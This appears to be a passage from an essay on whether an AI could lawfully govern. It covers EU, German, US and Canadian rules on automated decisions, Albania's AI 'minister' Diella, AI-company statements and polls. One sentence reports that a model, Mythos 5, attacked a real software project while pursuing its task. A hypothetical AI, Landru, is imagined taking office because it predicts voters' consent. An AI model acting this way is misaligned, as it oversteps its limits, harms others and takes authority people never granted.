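Binding European law allows more automated decisions than the resolution suggests. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan would normally count.

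The article makes three exceptions, allowing a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards. With contracts and consent, people can always ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The article does not list these rights for decisions authorized by law, though an explanatory passage in the regulation says the safeguards should include human intervention. So a legislature can permit automated decisions that a company could not make on its own authority.

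Since 2017, Germany's law on administrative procedure has let authorities issue decisions entirely by machine, but only if a specific law allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. Under this rule, a computer may apply a benefit formula but not decide whether a claimant's circumstances justify an exception. Parliament could relax the limit on discretion and judgment with an ordinary statute.

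Canada's federal directive on automated decisions sorts them into four levels of impact and requires a human to make the final decision at the top two. An AI could therefore handle a minor permit from start to finish, but not a decision that could permanently change someone's life.

Rules like these are easy to evade if an official can approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a welfare office that nearly always followed an AI's advice might be making automated decisions, even if an official signed every letter.

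Article 22 applies only to decisions about individuals. It would apply if Landru's software refused one family's housing benefit, but not if Landru raised the sales tax for everyone. European privacy law therefore limits the smallest transfers of authority more directly than the largest. The main legal obstacles to an AI legislature are constitutions, such as Germany's, which protects its elected parliament.

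### The American rule against delegating legislative power

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not give that power away. This rule resembles Locke's view that a legislature may make laws but not legislators. A statute that made an AI the national legislature would plainly violate the rule.

The rule is weak for smaller transfers of power. Since 1928, the US Supreme Court has let Congress authorize other bodies to make binding rules as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. 1935 is the only year in which the court struck down statutes for giving the president or an agency too much discretion. In June 2025, it declined to tighten the rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, voting 6–3 to uphold a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission decide how much telephone companies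 must pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers.

The same case is a useful precedent for AI because the commission relied on a private company to work out the figures. Critics said the company was really setting the charge. The court held that the company only gave advice and the commission made the decision. Yet under the commission's rules, the proposed charge takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. An AI could presumably propose charges on the same terms. Under American law it would count as an adviser, although in practice it might make nearly every decision.

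The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that agencies can use machine learning without breaking the rule against delegation. A machine-learning system needs a mathematically defined goal, such as predicting, with as few errors as possible, which factories will break pollution limits. Such a goal is much more precise than instructions that courts have accepted, like regulating broadcasting in "the public interest". Delegation to private parties faces stricter rules because courts worry that a company will use public power for its own benefit, but Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm has no business interests of its own.

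Their argument works well for the systems they had in mind, which made predictions for a fixed purpose. It is weaker for current AI models, which people instruct in ordinary language. An official who tells a model to write a fair rule on truck safety has not given it a precise goal. Developers trained the model on mathematical goals that had little to do with trucks, and nobody can infer its present aims from those goals. The point about self-interest is also weaker, because Mythos 5 had no business interests but still attacked a real software project while pursuing its task.

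Agencies have already begun to use such models to write rules. The news organization ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. In a demonstration, a presenter told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work. Other parts of administrative law may restrain this more than the rule against delegation does. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, respond to important comments and give reasons that a court can review. An agency that could not explain why its rule was better than the alternatives might lose in court, whether a person or a model wrote the rule.

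### Albania's AI minister

Albania came closest to giving an AI a political office. Diella began in January 2025 as an AI assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. He said the ministries would gradually hand over to Diella the decisions about who wins public contracts, and that this would make tenders "100% free of corruption".

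Diella could not legally be a minister, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, and only adult citizens are eligible. President Bajram Begaj's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. It gave the software no office, so Diella was legally a tool of Rama's.

Parliament approved Rama's government on 18 September with 82 of its 140 votes, despite protests from opposition members. In a video played to the chamber, Diella said it was there to help people, not replace them. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would take the matter to the Constitutional Court.

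This was a weak form of democratic authorization. Rama won the election in May 2025 and publicly raised the idea of AI ministries that summer, so voters did not know about it when they chose him. Albania's parliament voted on the whole government, so members could not accept the cabinet but reject Diella. Most British voters had not expected the Bank of England's independence either, but the British Parliament at least passed a detailed law on it.

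People can still corrupt a decision after it moves to software, because somebody has to write the requirements for a contract, choose the data and maintain the system. In December 2025, a court placed the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The accusations did not involve Diella's decisions, but they concerned the people a bidder would have had a reason to bribe.

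The actress Anila Bisha lent her face and voice to Diella when it was an assistant on the government website. In early 2026, she went to court over their use for Diella as a minister, which she said she had never agreed to. Citizens who had accepted the assistant had not agreed to its becoming a minister either, but they had no contract to sue over.

The United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, announced in June 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet in January 2026, but only as an advisory member.

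### What AI companies say

On 30 November 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only when the companies can show adequate safeguards.

This statement covers what OpenAI would build and doesn't resolve the puzzle about voting. If a country voted to let an AI make its laws and could dismiss it at any time, some people would say that humans had surrendered control and others that they had exercised it. It also matters which humans are in control, because a company that kept command of an AI legislature would satisfy a promise of human control even though its executives ruled everyone else.

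Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats giving AIs irrevocable power over important matters as a much bigger step than gradually giving its models more autonomy, as the company expects to do. Such decisions "warrant extreme caution", and Anthropic wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. It also worries that people will make them by accident. A parliament might do so by extending an AI's job one subject at a time.

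In its constitution, Anthropic objects to such a grant mainly because of timing and evidence, and does not say it would always be illegitimate. This objection is closer to the argument from error correction than to Rousseau's claim that a people cannot give away its will. If the evidence became good enough, Anthropic's position might allow a transfer that Rousseau would still call void.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists virtues the company hopes Claude will have, including a "willingness to refuse power it shouldn't be granted" and cooperation with ways of overseeing and revoking power. Claude could therefore decline an office that a referendum offered it. This would not obviously wrong the voters, since people may decline nominations too. But Anthropic trains Claude, so a private company would have strongly influenced which offers the AI accepts. A country that wanted an AI government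 could look for a more willing model, which might well be a worse choice.

Company policies can also change without a vote. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology make the city's decisions. OpenAI shut down his access during the campaign because it did not allow political campaigning with its tools. A supplier had interfered with a candidate's central promise before any voter could judge it, though many people will think the shutdown was sensible. A supplier could do the same to a government in office.

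### What people tell pollsters

In a survey published in 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would give some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of respondents in Britain were against. Many newspapers reported the survey as a sign that Europeans were ready for AI politicians.

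The survey came out before ChatGPT, so few respondents could have used a system that discussed politics sensibly. It was also small. If the sample was spread evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. Support in Estonia, reported as 56%, could therefore have been anywhere from about 50% to 62%.

Two American surveys from 2025 seem to conflict. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults what part AI should play in various activities, and a majority said it should have no role at all in deciding how to govern the country. In the autumn, the polling firm Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed likely voters under 40, and 41% supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions.

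The difference in age and the wording of the questions may each explain part of this. Pew let people choose between a big role, a small role and no role, whereas Heartland asked for reactions to a specific proposal. Heartland opposes AI rule and presented its result as a warning, so it had a reason to want a striking number. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, a minority of younger voters, large enough to win a referendum with help from older ones, would already consider giving AI much more authority than control over interest rates.

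AI candidates have won few votes in real elections. Miller received 327 of more than 11,000 votes in Cheyenne. In Britain's general election in July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to let an AI and its users guide his votes in Parliament. He received 179 votes. Telling a pollster that you like an idea is much easier than voting for someone who would carry it out. But both men were outsiders whom most people would have ignored anyway, so these results don't show that voters reject AI rule in principle.

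### Why a poll is not a vote

Even if 80% of a country told pollsters that they wanted Landru to rule, it would not yet have the right to. The poll would show that people approved of the idea, but authorizing Landru is a separate act that they would not yet have taken.

People also answer differently when their answers have consequences. Someone who expects a survey to change nothing has little reason to find out who built the AI or whether anyone could remove it, and survey questions usually leave these details out. If half of the 41% in the Heartland poll would insist on being able to dismiss the AI, only about a fifth of the young voters polled would support a permanent transfer. The poll results would not distinguish the two groups.

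A good random sample may represent the public's opinions better than a referendum in which half the country stays at home. But people outside the sample have no chance to take part, while those who stay at home during a referendum could have voted. Lafont's objection to small groups of citizens therefore applies to polls too. The approval of a thousand strangers gives people outside the sample no reason to accept a new government.

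The difference matters especially for Landru, which learns what people want from surveys and social media. If Landru correctly predicted that the citizens would vote to put it in charge, and took office on that basis, it would be like the assistant who orders the furniture you would have chosen. A government could reasonably use the same surveys to decide whether to hold a referendum. But if the government skipped the referendum because the polls were clear, opponents would never get a campaign to change people's minds.
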